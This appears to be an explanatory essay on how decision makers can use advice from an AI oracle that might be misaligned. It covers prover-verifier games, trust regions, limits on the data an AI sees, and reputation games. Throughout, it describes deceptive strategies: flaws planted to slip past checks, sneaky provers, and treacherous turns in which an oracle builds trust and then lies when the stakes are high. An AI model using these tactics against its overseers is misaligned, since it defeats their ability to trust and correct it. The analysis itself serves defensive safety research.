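If the advisee can easily work out the output for any inputs, it can test each suggestion before using it. An anti-aligned oracle can then only waste a little of the advisee's time, so the oracle is worth consulting unless p is very low.

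If the advisee can work out the output only for some inputs, an aligned oracle will probably look for the best one among those. For example, suppose the advisee would get 50 alone, the best input it can check is worth 70, and the best input overall is worth 100. An advisee that accepts only suggestions it can check gains 20 when the oracle is aligned and loses nothing when it is anti-aligned. If it also accepted suggestions it couldn't check, it could gain 50 from an aligned oracle, but an anti-aligned one might leave it with 0. In that case, the riskier policy is better on average only if p, the probability that the oracle is aligned, is above 62.5%.

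The hardest case is when the advisee can check every suggestion, but only with some error. The oracle will probably suggest something the advisee would accept if it thought the suggestion had been generated at random. But an aligned oracle looks for suggestions that are better than they seem, and an anti-aligned one for suggestions that are worse. Miller and colleagues conclude that the advice is likely to be either much better or much worse than it appears.

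In one example, an advisee is designing the cheapest bridge that will survive a stress test in a physics simulation. An anti-aligned oracle would suggest changes that seem to improve the design but introduce a hidden flaw. To use invented numbers, suppose the oracle suggests removing some braces, which would save $100,000. According to the advisee's calculations, the bridge will hold. Of all the changes that pass these calculations, 1% would make the bridge collapse, at a cost of $5 million.

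If the change had been picked at random from those that pass, it would be worth $50,000 on average, so the advisee should accept it. If an aligned oracle picked it, the bridge will hold and the advisee will save $100,000. If an anti-aligned oracle picked it, it almost certainly belongs to the 1%, and the advisee will lose $4.9 million. By the threshold rule, the advisee should accept the change only if p is above 4.9 / (0.1 + 4.9), or 98%.

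In this example, the change is worth twice as much as it seems if the oracle is aligned, but it is a disaster if the oracle is anti-aligned. The good surprise will often be smaller than the bad one, especially if the aligned oracle suggests only ideas that the advisee can appreciate. The claim also applies best to a single decision, because an anti-aligned oracle that expects to be consulted again might give some ordinary good advice first.

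### Checks that the oracle can plan around

The advisee's calculations are 99% reliable for changes picked at random but nearly useless against an anti-aligned oracle that knows what they leave out. If the calculations account for the weight of traffic but not the wind, the oracle can suggest a change that fails only in the wind.

Keeping the choice of check secret helps a little. Suppose the advisee has time to run one of ten stress tests, and the oracle's flaw would show up in only one of them. An oracle that knows which test is coming can always choose a flaw that the test would miss. Picking the test at random catches the flaw 10% of the time, but this lowers the threshold for p only from 98% to 97.8%. At p = 0.5, the advisee would have to catch about 98% of the oracle's flaws for the change to be worth accepting. A surprise test also can't catch a flaw that none of the ten tests would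 reveal. Testing the oracle with questions whose answers the advisee already knows has the same problem if the oracle can recognise those questions.

If only good advice can pass a check, an anti-aligned oracle can pass it only by helping the advisee. For instance, the advisee could run the same simulation that will decide its payoff, or work through every reply to a supposed forced checkmate.

Computer scientists study this kind of check in *prover-verifier games*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. A check is *complete* if the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct answers, and *sound* if no prover can make it accept a wrong one. The bridge calculations are not sound, because some dangerous designs pass. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) shows that the game can work well if the verifier commits to its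 check first, knowing that the prover will respond to it, but leads to bad solutions if the prover commits first. An advisee should likewise choose a check that would still work if the oracle knew all about it.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to play a prover-verifier game with school mathematics problems. They told a large model to be either helpful or sneaky, with equal probability. It earned rewards for getting a much smaller model to accept correct solutions when helpful and wrong solutions when sneaky. After each round, the researchers retrained the smaller model to recognise the latest tricks.

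The smaller model became harder to fool over the rounds. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful solutions. But the sneaky solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to a single subtle one, such as a misreading of the problem, and people became worse at judging them. That last result comes from a pilot study with some design flaws. The smaller model also trained on problems with known answers, an advantage most advisees lack.

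A model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, whose solutions people found hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that accuracy in the earlier study was 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other. They avoided nearly all of this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution to make it easier to check. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

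If an aligned oracle could do the same in chess, it could explain its best move instead of replacing it with a simpler one. This may often be impossible, because some strong chess moves may have no short explanation. Current language models also make mistakes when they try. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plausible sequences of moves that stopped making sense after several moves. Giving models tools to check the rules and the positions of the pieces removed most of the basic errors. The remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as overlooking a defence, and an advisee that checked only whether the moves were legal would have missed them.

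## Limiting how much the advice can change the decision

An advisee that can't check a suggestion has options between following it and ignoring it. It can limit how much the advice changes its mind, or seek advice only where a bad answer would do limited harm. Economists have recently worked out a version of each approach for AI systems that may be misaligned.

### Capping the strength of the advice

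Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an advisee who has some evidence of her own and an adviser who has different evidence about the same question. The adviser reports how likely it thinks each possible answer is, for example a 90% chance that a patient is sick. With probability p, the adviser is aligned and reports what it really believes. Otherwise, it may send any message at all. The advisee knows p and how good the adviser's evidence is, but makes no assumption about what a misaligned adviser would say. She chooses the rule that maximises

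p × (her result if the reports are honest) + (1 − p) × (her worst result under any false reports).

The misaligned adviser in this formula behaves exactly like an anti-aligned oracle that knows the advisee's rule. Dworczak and Smolin model it this way because the advisee may be unable to rule out any particular kind of bad output. They do not claim that misaligned AI systems are actually this hostile.

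Every optimal rule is provably equivalent to one with a *trust region*, a connected set of beliefs that the advisee is willing to accept from the adviser. If the reported belief is inside the region, she accepts it and combines it with her own evidence by Bayes' rule. If it is outside, she acts as if the adviser had reported the closest belief on the region's boundary, meaning the one she would lose least by acting on if the actual report were true.

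In their main example, a doctor decides whether to send a patient for further tests. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The doctor learns something from an interview and the AI learns something from an X-ray, and each one's evidence is equally likely to point to any probability of sickness from 0 to 100%. The doctor wants to test the sick and send the healthy home, and both mistakes are equally bad. If p is 50% or less, she should ignore the AI. Above 50%, her trust region starts at

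(√((1 − p)(1 + 2p)) − (1 − p)) / 2p

and ends at 1 minus that number.

When p is 75%, the region runs from 36% to 64%. Suppose the AI reports a 95% chance that the patient is sick, while the doctor's own evidence suggests 30%. If she took the report at face value, the two would combine to 89%, and she would order the tests. With the trust region, she treats the report as 64%, so the two combine to 43%, and she sends the patient home. However high the AI's report, she would order the tests only if her own evidence suggested more than 36%.

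The table shows how often the doctor decides correctly if a misaligned AI does as much harm as it can. The percentages are calculated from Dworczak and Smolin's assumptions. She would be right 75% of the time without the AI and 83% with an AI she knew to be aligned.

| p | Trust region | Correct if she takes every report at face value | Correct if she uses the trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
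| 75% | 36% to 64% | 68.8% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 77.5% | 79.7% |

A doctor who takes every report at face value does better without the AI unless p is above about 86%. With the trust region, the AI helps whenever p is above 50%, though at p = 75% she gets only about a fifth of the improvement that a fully trusted AI would bring. Even at p = 99%, she should treat any report above 92% as if it were 92%.

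### Why the cap works

If the doctor believed every report, an anti-aligned AI that had seen a healthy X-ray would report a 100% chance of sickness. She would then order tests regardless of what she had learned from the interview. If reports were capped at 64%, the lie would lead her to order tests only for patients whose interviews had already suggested at least a 36% chance of sickness.

The cap also discards good advice. At p = 75%, an aligned AI's honest report falls outside the trust region 72% of the time. A wider region would let the doctor use more of what an aligned AI knows but also let an anti-aligned AI push her further in the wrong direction, so the best region balances these two effects.

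The boundary follows from Bayes' rule if an anti-aligned AI lies as effectively as it can. Such an AI has no reason to send a moderate report, because an extreme one does more harm. Any report between 36% and 64% must therefore come from an aligned AI, and the doctor can safely believe it. A report above 64% could come from either kind. About 68% of these reports come from an aligned AI, whose evidence on average suggests an 82% chance of sickness. The other 32% come from an anti-aligned AI, whose evidence on average suggests only 25%. Averaging the two with these weights gives a 64% chance of sickness, which is the boundary.

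The doctor will treat all reports above 64% alike only if the anti-aligned AI sends the most extreme ones most often. In the simplest equilibrium of this kind, the AI is 87% likely to be aligned after a report of 70%, but only 52% likely after a report close to 100%. Similarly, in the door game, the anti-aligned oracle sometimes names the right door to keep the advisee from learning too much from its lies.

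Because each side responds optimally to the other, the doctor doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. She also couldn't guarantee herself a better result even if she knew the anti-aligned AI's strategy. She discounts the AI's evidence, but she should always give her own evidence full weight.

The trust region can be asymmetric. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering a needless test, the region shifts upwards, so the doctor accepts higher reports and becomes more sceptical of low ones. When sickness already seems likely, she would order tests for most patients anyway, so a false high report changes fewer of her decisions.

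### How likely alignment has to be

With two possible answers, such as sick or healthy, the AI can help only if it is more than 50% likely to be aligned. With N possible answers, Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold is between 1/N and 50%, depending on what the AI knows. These figures assume that any information, however slight, would be useful to the advisee.

The door game's threshold of 1/N is the lowest possible, because an anti-aligned oracle needs N − 1 lies to cancel out each truthful message from an aligned one. But the threshold can stay at 50% however many answers there are. In one of the paper's examples, the oracle's possible beliefs are spread evenly around a central point, so every belief has an opposite. An anti-aligned oracle can report the opposite of what it believes. If the oracle is equally likely to be aligned or anti-aligned, the true and false reports cancel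 out.

A cap is useless when the advisee has only two options and no evidence of her own. Suppose a share is equally likely to gain $3 or lose $1, and the oracle knows which. An investor without the oracle should always buy, for an average profit of $1. She would buy only the winners if she followed an aligned oracle, making $1.50 on average, and only the losers if she followed an anti-aligned one, losing $0.50 on average. Compared with always buying, she therefore stands to gain $0.50 or lose $1.50, so by the threshold rule for a single suggestion she should follow the oracle only if p is above 75%.

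Capping the oracle's reports wouldn't help this investor, because she buys the share whether she thinks it is 64% or 95% likely to rise. Dworczak and Smolin find that in decisions of this kind it is nearly always best to trust the oracle completely or not at all, and never best to trust it when p is below 50%. A cap can help the doctor because she has her interview to weigh against the report. It could also help a cautious investor who could choose how many shares to buy.

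Chess fits the model less well. A player could cap how far the oracle's opinion of a position changes her own, but she must either play a suggested move or reject it. The model also assumes the advisee knows how good or bad each action would be under each possible answer, but a player considering a strange move may not know how much harm it could do.

An advisee that isn't sure of p can use the lowest value it can't rule out. The guaranteed result never falls as p rises, so a doctor who is sure only that p is at least 75% should use the region from 36% to 64%. If she can't rule out that p is zero, then by the same reasoning she should ignore the AI.

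### Choosing what to show the AI

An advisee can also limit the harm before it hears any advice, by controlling what the AI can give advice about. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a case in which 40% of a hospital's patients need a risky treatment, but nobody knows which ones. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without more information, the hospital should treat nobody.

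Now suppose the hospital gives an AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI knows how the attribute relates to the need for treatment and reports what share of each group needs it. The hospital treats a group if the reported share is at least half.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an aligned AI reports this. The hospital treats them and gets an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. An anti-aligned AI with the same information would report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group does. The hospital would then treat the whole larger group, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

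The hospital's records wouldn't expose this lie. They show that 40% of patients need treatment but not how many of those patients are in each group, so the AI can misreport the split as long as the total matches. It does here, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. Records for each group would expose the lie, but a hospital that had them could choose whom to treat without the AI.

Fudenberg and Liang describe each choice of attribute by its best and worst payoffs, and look for choices where neither payoff can improve without making the other worse. Three of these choices matter most in the example:

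| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust point: the attribute separates 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Hedge point: the attribute separates just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Distrust point: the AI gets no attribute | 0 | 0 |

The hedge point works because the smaller group is the only one the AI can persuade the hospital to treat. The larger group contains more than 80% of the patients, so to get it treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of that group, or more than 40% of all patients, need treatment, which the hospital knows is false. The hospital gives up half of the possible gain and avoids two-thirds of the possible loss.

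If the hospital weights the best case by p and the worst case by 1 − p, the trust point is worth p − 0.6 and the hedge point is worth 0.4p − 0.2. The hospital should ignore the AI when p is below 50%, hedge when p is between 50% and 67%, and trust the AI when p is higher. At p = 60%, full trust is worth nothing on average, while hedging is worth 0.04 per patient.

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the hospital can limit the effect of the AI's advice by revealing only attributes that few patients have. Suppose that 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that 1% of them have. At most, its advice can get that 1% treated rightly or wrongly. A larger group raises the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount, so on average the hospital does best to use the AI fully when p is above 50% and not at all when p is lower. Revealing only rare attributes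 is useful to a hospital that has a fixed limit on harm, such as one that will not risk mistreating more than 10% of its patients.

A hospital with several kinds of patient should start limiting the AI's influence at a different value of p for each group. In one example, the treatment would help 65% of one group and 52% of another. Once p falls below 87.5%, the hospital hedges in the 65% group by choosing an attribute that lets the AI affect the treatment of at most 30% of that group. Hedging in the 52% group would let the AI affect the treatment of only 4% of that group, which gives up nearly all of the AI's value, so the hospital waits until p is about 52%. When p is below 50%, it stops using the AI for both groups.

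### A stronger safeguard

Fudenberg and Liang (2026) substantially changed the model in a later version of the paper. The AI no longer reports how attributes relate to need. Instead, the hospital decides what fraction of each group to treat and the AI picks the patients, so the AI is more than an oracle. In the original example, fixing the rate at 40% improves the worst payoff from −0.6 to −0.4, keeps the best at 0.4, and removes the need for the hedge point.

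However, a limit on the treatment rate can't by itself make an AI that is probably misaligned worth using. Each increase in the best payoff lowers the worst one by the same amount, so p has to be above 50%.

The hospital can do better if it also limits how much the AI's data can reveal. Suppose that treatment helps 4/9 of patients and p is 37.5%. With unlimited data and a treatment rate of 4/9, the hospital would lose 1/9 per patient on average. Now suppose the hospital gives the AI data that might identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can't identify any set of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit. It also lets the AI choose only one-sixth of the patients for treatment. An aligned AI chooses patients who all benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. An anti-aligned AI makes the worst choice it can, but a third of its patients still benefit, so the payoff is −1/18. Weighted by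 p, the average is a gain of 1/36, even though the AI is more likely to be anti-aligned than aligned.

The safeguard works because an anti-aligned AI can't single out the patients the treatment would harm unless it knows who they are. Where treatment usually fails, the hospital should let the data show benefit clearly but may need to limit how clearly they show harm. Where treatment usually works, the AI is used to find the exceptions, so the hospital should let the data show harm clearly but may need to limit how clearly they show benefit.

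Fudenberg and Liang show that as p falls, the hospital should first stop using the AI for groups whose success rate is furthest from 50%. They illustrate this with three age groups. The cut-offs below are calculations for their example, assuming the hospital chooses the best limits for each group.

| Age | Patients whom treatment helps | Stop using the AI when p falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 10% |
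| 40–75 | 70% | 29% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 44% |

These figures follow from the threshold rule for a single suggestion. In the youngest group, the hospital can restrict the data so tightly that even the worst patients the AI can find have nearly a 44% chance of benefiting. Treating one of them loses only 0.11 on average, while treating a patient who is certain to benefit gains 1, so the threshold is 0.11/1.11, or 10%. In the oldest group, the hospital can't guarantee more than a 10% chance of benefit, so a bad choice loses 0.8 on average and the threshold is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. Close to these thresholds, however, the restrictions are so tight that the AI affects very few patients and hardly changes the overall result.

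This approach is weak because the hospital has to know how much the data could reveal without knowing what they reveal. A very capable AI might find a pattern in an X-ray or a set of clinical notes that the hospital thought uninformative. An anti-aligned AI could then choose patients who were much worse than the hospital had allowed for. The paper assumes the hospital can simply choose the limits, and leaves open how to derive them from real data.

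### What each model assumes about the enemy

In both models, a misaligned AI does as much harm as it can, but its opportunities to do so differ. In *Robust Trust*, the advisee knows how good the AI's evidence is and is unsure only whether the AI will report it honestly. In *Friend or Foe*, the hospital doesn't know whether the data are useful at all. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) point out this difference in an intermediate draft, and add that the advisee in Dworczak and Smolin's model has no control over the AI's information.

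The hospital's worst case therefore combines an anti-aligned AI with the data that let it do the most harm, and its best case combines an aligned AI with the data that let it do the most good. This can exaggerate the stakes. At the hedge point, for example, suppose that everyone in the small group needs treatment. An aligned AI makes the hospital 0.2 better off, while an anti-aligned AI can at worst persuade it to treat nobody, which it would have done anyway. If nobody in the group needs treatment, an aligned AI adds nothing, and an anti-aligned AI makes the hospital 0.2 worse off. If both situations are equally likely whichever AI the hospital has, the average gain and the average loss are each 0.1. The hospital should still ignore the AI when p is below 50%, but it has only half as much at stake. Fudenberg and Liang leave it to future work to separate uncertainty about the AI's alignment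 from uncertainty about the data.

The models also differ on whether to share information with the AI. The doctor in Dworczak and Smolin's model should never tell the AI what she learned from the interview, because she can combine the evidence herself and an anti-aligned AI could use what she learned to choose a better lie. The hospital has to share some data because the AI's role is to interpret them.

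### Planning for the worst case or the average

An advisee that cared only about the worst case would never listen to an oracle that might be anti-aligned. Both papers avoid this by giving some weight to the best case, an approach Hurwicz introduced in 1951. If the weight is the probability of alignment, the advisee maximises expected value over the two types of oracle, while assuming a misaligned one behaves as badly as possible.

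This assumption does no harm against a truly anti-aligned oracle, which will do its worst anyway, but it can be too pessimistic when the oracle might be misaligned in some milder way. Suppose the doctor's AI is aligned with probability 75% and otherwise reports random numbers. Her best rule is to move every report a quarter of the way towards 50%, so she treats 95% as 84%. The table compares this rule with the trust region, again using calculations from Dworczak and Smolin's example.

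| The doctor's rule | Correct if a misaligned AI reports random numbers | Correct if a misaligned AI does its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Move each report towards 50% | 79.7% | 72.7% |
| Use the trust region | 78.5% | 76.7% |

With the trust region, the doctor does 1.2 percentage points worse if the misaligned AI is merely random, and 4 points better if it is hostile. It is the better of the two rules if she thinks a misaligned AI is more than about 23% likely to be hostile. With a reliable estimate of that probability, she could design a rule for the mixture of random and hostile AIs and do at least as well as with either rule.

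The case for expected value is strongest when the advisee has such estimates. Herrmann and colleagues rely on them in their box example, where Alice knows exactly how Bob might overvalue or undervalue each payoff. This would be much harder to know about an oracle that understood far more than the advisee. A hostile oracle would also have a reason to seem random if that made the doctor adjust its reports only slightly.

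The strongest argument against the trust region is that it may discard the advice that matters most. If the X-ray shows a rare emergency that the interview can't reveal, an aligned AI's report of 99.9% has no more effect than a report of 64%. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that an extreme recommendation could lead to further tests or a second reading instead of an automatic cap. This would preserve some of the value of a correct warning if there is time to investigate and the second reader doesn't depend on the same AI.

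Maximising expected value can also mean taking more risk than an institution would accept. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and p is 51%. In the 2025 model, the hospital maximises its average payoff by giving the AI full scope. This gains only 0.006 per patient and carries a 49% chance of treating 30% of all patients for no benefit. A hospital that won't risk mistreating more than 1% of its patients can still use the AI by revealing only an attribute that 1% of them have, but its expected gain falls to 0.0002 per patient.

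## Learning from a record of good advice

An advisee that consults the same oracle repeatedly can check how the oracle's earlier suggestions turned out. If the only concern were incompetence, a long run of good suggestions would be strong evidence that the next one is good too. But an anti-aligned oracle can give good suggestions to earn the advisee's trust, so that the advisee follows a bad one when more is at stake.

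*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and this credibility can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But it also gives an enemy a reason to act as a friend until it can gain more by exploiting its reputation than by keeping it. People sometimes do this in laboratory experiments. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) reports that malevolent senders told the truth until the most important round and then lied roughly 25% of the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that chess oracles might show something similar to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AGI's good behaviour turns out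 to have been a cover.

### When an enemy tells the truth

A simplified game, which is not Sobel's own model, shows when an enemy would do this. In each of two rounds, a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and the advisee picks a door. It wins x1 in the first round if it finds the prize and loses x1 if it doesn't. The second round works the same way with x2. After each round, the advisee learns where the prize was. An aligned oracle always tells the truth, and an anti-aligned oracle gains whatever the advisee loses. The baseline is an expected payoff of zero, because an advisee that ignores the oracle finds the prize half the time.

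Suppose first that p is above 50%, so the advisee follows the oracle in the first round. If an anti-aligned oracle lies, it gains x1, but the advisee then knows what it is and ignores it. If it tells the truth, it loses x1 but can lie in the second round and gain x2. Telling the truth is therefore better for it when x2 − x1 is greater than x1, or

x2 > 2·x1.

For example, suppose p is 60% and the stakes are $100 and then $500. Both kinds of oracle tell the truth in the first round, so the advisee wins $100, but the probability that its oracle is aligned stays at 60%. Following the advice in the second round wins another $100 on average. If the second stake were only $150, an anti-aligned oracle would lie immediately, so a truthful answer in the first round would prove that the oracle was aligned.

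An advisee can make an expensive mistake by assuming that anti-aligned oracles lie at a fixed rate. Suppose p is 60% and the oracle has answered ten minor questions correctly. If anti-aligned oracles lied half the time, the posterior probability that this oracle is aligned would be 99.9%, and the advisee would be right to follow advice that gains it $1 if the oracle is aligned and loses it $500 if the oracle is anti-aligned. But an anti-aligned oracle that understood this advisee would have answered all ten questions correctly. The probability that the oracle is aligned would then still be 60%, and following the advice would lose about $199 on average.

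### An oracle that is probably hostile

Suppose p is 40% and the stakes are again $100 and $500. The advisee should ignore the oracle if there is only one round, but should follow its advice in the first round if there are two.

An anti-aligned oracle can't gain by always telling the truth in the first round. The posterior would stay at 40%, so the advisee would ignore the second piece of advice, and the oracle would have given away $100. Always lying doesn't work either, because a truthful first answer would then prove that an oracle was aligned. An anti-aligned oracle would do better to tell the truth and then exploit the advisee's complete trust.

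In equilibrium, the anti-aligned oracle lies in the first round with probability 1/3. The advisee then hears the truth from an aligned oracle 40% of the time and from an anti-aligned one 0.6 × 2/3, or another 40% of the time. A truthful answer therefore raises the posterior from 40% to 50%. Since an anti-aligned oracle always lies in the second round, the advice is now as likely to be wrong as right, and the advisee may as well follow it or toss a coin. It follows with probability

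2·x1 / x2,

which is 40% in this example. This makes the anti-aligned oracle indifferent in the first round. It gains $100 if it lies. If it tells the truth, it loses $100 and then gains 40% of $500 on average, which also leaves it $100 ahead.

The advisee hears the truth in the first round 80% of the time, so following the advice wins $60 on average. The second round adds nothing, because a good first answer raises the advisee's trust only to the point where the next answer is worthless.

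More generally, when p is below 50% and the second stake is more than twice the first, the first answer is right with probability 2p, so the oracle is worth following in the first round if p is above 25%. In a single round, p would have to be above 50%. If p is below 25% and the anti-aligned oracle told the truth often enough to make the first answer worth following, the advisee would not listen in the second round.

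### Prizes and traps

Miller and colleagues describe two games that show when good advice can prove alignment. In the first, the advisee must open two doors, and the oracle suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. If p is not too low, there is a separating equilibrium in which an aligned oracle names the door with the great prize first, and the advisee trusts the second suggestion only if it found that prize behind the first door.

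Suppose there are twelve doors and the prizes are $100 and then $10. An anti-aligned oracle could gain the advisee's trust only by helping it win $100, and could then use that trust only to keep it from winning $10, so the oracle would rather reveal that it is anti-aligned.

The second game adds a trap behind one of the empty doors. The trap does nothing if the advisee opens it first, but great harm if opened second. If that harm is $1,000, an anti-aligned oracle would give up $100 to be trusted about the second door. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no separating equilibrium, because the anti-aligned oracle would copy anything that made the advisee trust an aligned one.

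But the two oracles need not behave exactly alike. Suppose an aligned oracle names the great prize first and the small prize second. The advisee would lose $90 on average by choosing the second door blindly, so it should follow the second suggestion only if the posterior is above about 90%. If p is 40%, the advisee would not trust an anti-aligned oracle that always gave away the great prize. In equilibrium, the anti-aligned oracle gives the prize away only about 7% of the time. Finding the great prize raises the probability that the oracle is aligned from 40% to 90%, but the advice about the second door is still no better than a guess.

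An aligned oracle may have a better plan, which Miller and colleagues don't discuss. It can tell the advisee to open the trapped door first, when the trap is harmless, and then name the door with the great prize. An anti-aligned oracle would not copy this, because once the trap was gone, it could do nothing worse than name an empty door. It would do more harm by naming an empty door first. That would reveal that it was anti-aligned, but the advisee would then have to guess the second door and would lose $81 on average. So if the advisee can recognise the trap on opening the door, this advice proves that the oracle is aligned.

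Good advice proves alignment only if an anti-aligned oracle would lose more by giving it than it could gain from being trusted later. In the game with two doors, an anti-aligned oracle gives up 2·x1 by telling the truth, because it loses x1 when it could have gained x1, and it can gain at most x2 from later trust. In chess, pointing out a forced win meets this condition, but suggesting a sound opening move does not. Outside games, the advisee may not know how much its future trust is worth to the oracle. Even an anti-aligned oracle has a reason to answer this year's questions well if it expects much more important questions next year.

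### Starting with small stakes

An advisee that can choose the stakes can use them to make an anti-aligned oracle reveal itself cheaply. The table shows the advisee's average winnings in the two-door game for different ways of dividing $30 in stakes.

| Stakes | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision of $30 | $0 | $6 | $24 |
| $20, then $10 | $3 | $10 | $25 |
| $15, then $15 | $4.50 | $12 | $25.50 |
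| $10, then $20 | $6 | $14 | $26 |
| $3, then $27 | $1.80 | $8.40 | $24.60 |
| The advisee knows the oracle's type | $12 | $18 | $27 |

For any p above 25%, it is best to make the second stake twice the first. A smaller first stake gives the anti-aligned oracle more reason to wait for the second decision, while a larger one lets it do more damage before the advisee finds out.

With more rounds, the advisee can do much better. Suppose it makes ten decisions with stakes of $1, $2, $4 and so on up to $512, and follows the oracle until the first wrong answer. An aligned oracle wins it $1,023. An anti-aligned oracle that first lies when the stake is $64 costs it $64, but the advisee has already won $63 from earlier advice, so it loses $1 overall. This net loss is the same whichever round the oracle chooses for its first lie. The advisee therefore gains on average if p is above 1/1,024. At p =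 10%, it wins $101.40 on average, 90 cents less than if it knew the oracle's type from the start.

This rule requires no assumptions about the enemy's strategy, but it works only under unusually convenient conditions. The advisee must have suitable small questions to ask and must learn whether each answer was right before asking the next. The early gains must also be able to offset the final loss. Winning $511 nearly offsets losing $512, but no number of small successes can offset a mistake that kills the advisee.

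*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows that starting with low stakes helps in a related game where the listener's motives are in doubt, rather than the adviser's. An informed sender advises a receiver who may be biased, and one of them controls the stakes. If the possible bias is large and the receiver's reputation is bad enough, the stakes grow over time. The larger the possible bias, the lower they start and the faster they grow. Both sides also prefer to spread the stakes over as many decisions as possible.

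The sender in this model doesn't want a biased receiver to reveal itself at once, because even a biased receiver makes better decisions for the sender when it is well informed. An advisee has no such reason to keep listening to an anti-aligned oracle.

This difference also makes the threat to stop listening more believable against an anti-aligned oracle than against an adviser who is only biased. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the threat never to believe a liar again in an endlessly repeated game. The parties can talk freely, so after a lie they may agree to start afresh if both would benefit. The paper shows that when they can renegotiate this way, the listener can't get close to its best possible result. But an advisee and an anti-aligned oracle have nothing to renegotiate, because anything that helps one hurts the other.

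### When honest advisers make mistakes

So far, one wrong answer has been enough to identify an enemy. If aligned oracles also make mistakes, an anti-aligned one can pass off its lies as errors. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1988; journal version 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with unreliable information. The advisers are market insiders and "gurus", who can profit from misleading announcements. Because investors can't easily tell a dishonest announcement from an honest mistake, an insider can manipulate the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on insider trading may be needed to keep prices informative.

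By Bayes' rule, an anti-aligned oracle can regain trust after a lie by giving right answers. Suppose the prior probability p that the oracle is aligned is 60%, an aligned oracle is wrong 10% of the time, and an anti-aligned one lies 30% of the time and is otherwise right. After a wrong answer, the probability that the oracle is aligned falls to 33%. Three right answers in a row bring it back above 50%.

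An anti-aligned oracle can also save its lies for the decisions that matter most. Suppose an advisee faces 90 decisions with a stake of $1 and ten with a stake of $20. An aligned oracle that errs at random 10% of the time wins the advisee $232 on average. An anti-aligned oracle that tells the truth about the small decisions and lies about the large ones costs the advisee $110. Both are right about 90% of the time. An advisee that recorded the stakes as well as the number of errors would notice that the errors fell on the large decisions, so a careful anti-aligned oracle would have to lie about some small decisions and tell the truth about some large ones. Keeping such a record therefore limits the harm, even if it doesn't reveal whether the oracle is aligned.

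Honest mistakes also weaken the rule of doubling the stakes until the first wrong answer. If an aligned oracle is right 90% of the time, it has a 39% chance of being right on all of the first nine decisions. The advisee would therefore usually stop listening before the $512 decision, which accounts for half of the total stakes. The advisee could forgive an error or two, but an anti-aligned oracle would then know how many lies it could tell before being ignored.

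In chess, mistakes are even harder to interpret. A player may not know which suggestion caused a loss after 40 moves, and never sees how the game would have gone with a suggestion they rejected.

### Honest advisers who protect their reputations

An honest adviser may also give bad advice so that people will listen in future. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser with imperfect information who speaks to the same decision maker twice. The adviser may be good, and want what the decision maker wants, or bad, and push for the same decision whatever the facts are.

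One of Morris's examples is a financial adviser who may be trying to get rid of surplus stock. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, a good adviser's information is right 75% of the time, and a bad adviser always says "buy". If the adviser says "don't buy", the investor knows the adviser is good. If the adviser says "buy" and the investment does badly, the probability that the adviser is good falls from 50% to 20%. It also falls, to 43%, even if the investment does well, because bad advisers say "buy" more often than good ones.

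A good adviser who expects the investment to do well therefore has to choose between helping the investor now and being believed later. The more the later decision matters, the more often good advisers say "don't buy" to distance themselves from bad ones. This makes "buy" look even more suspicious, so bad advisers have less to gain by saying it. If the later decision matters enough, the investor learns nothing from the first piece of advice about either the investment or the adviser, and good advisers can no longer set themselves apart.

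Morris identifies two benefits of judging advisers by their records, which may or may not outweigh this drawback. A bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to protect her reputation, and the decision maker learns something about whom to trust. If the first decision matters more than the second, a good adviser can be truthful in equilibrium, and judging her by her record helps. The information is lost completely only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which is also when the loss matters least. A longer relationship doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Morris's examples, advice may still be uninformative even though the interaction repeats forever and the good adviser is extremely patient.

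The problem need not arise with a truly anti-aligned oracle. Such an oracle wants the advisee to choose whichever answer is wrong, so it has no favourite answer, and no particular recommendation looks suspicious in itself. Morris notes that an honest adviser who is compared with an adviser of this kind loses no reputation by telling the truth. The problem could return if the advisee feared a misaligned oracle with a known aim, such as the one that only wants the opponent's queen captured. An aligned oracle might then avoid recommending the capture even when it was the best move.

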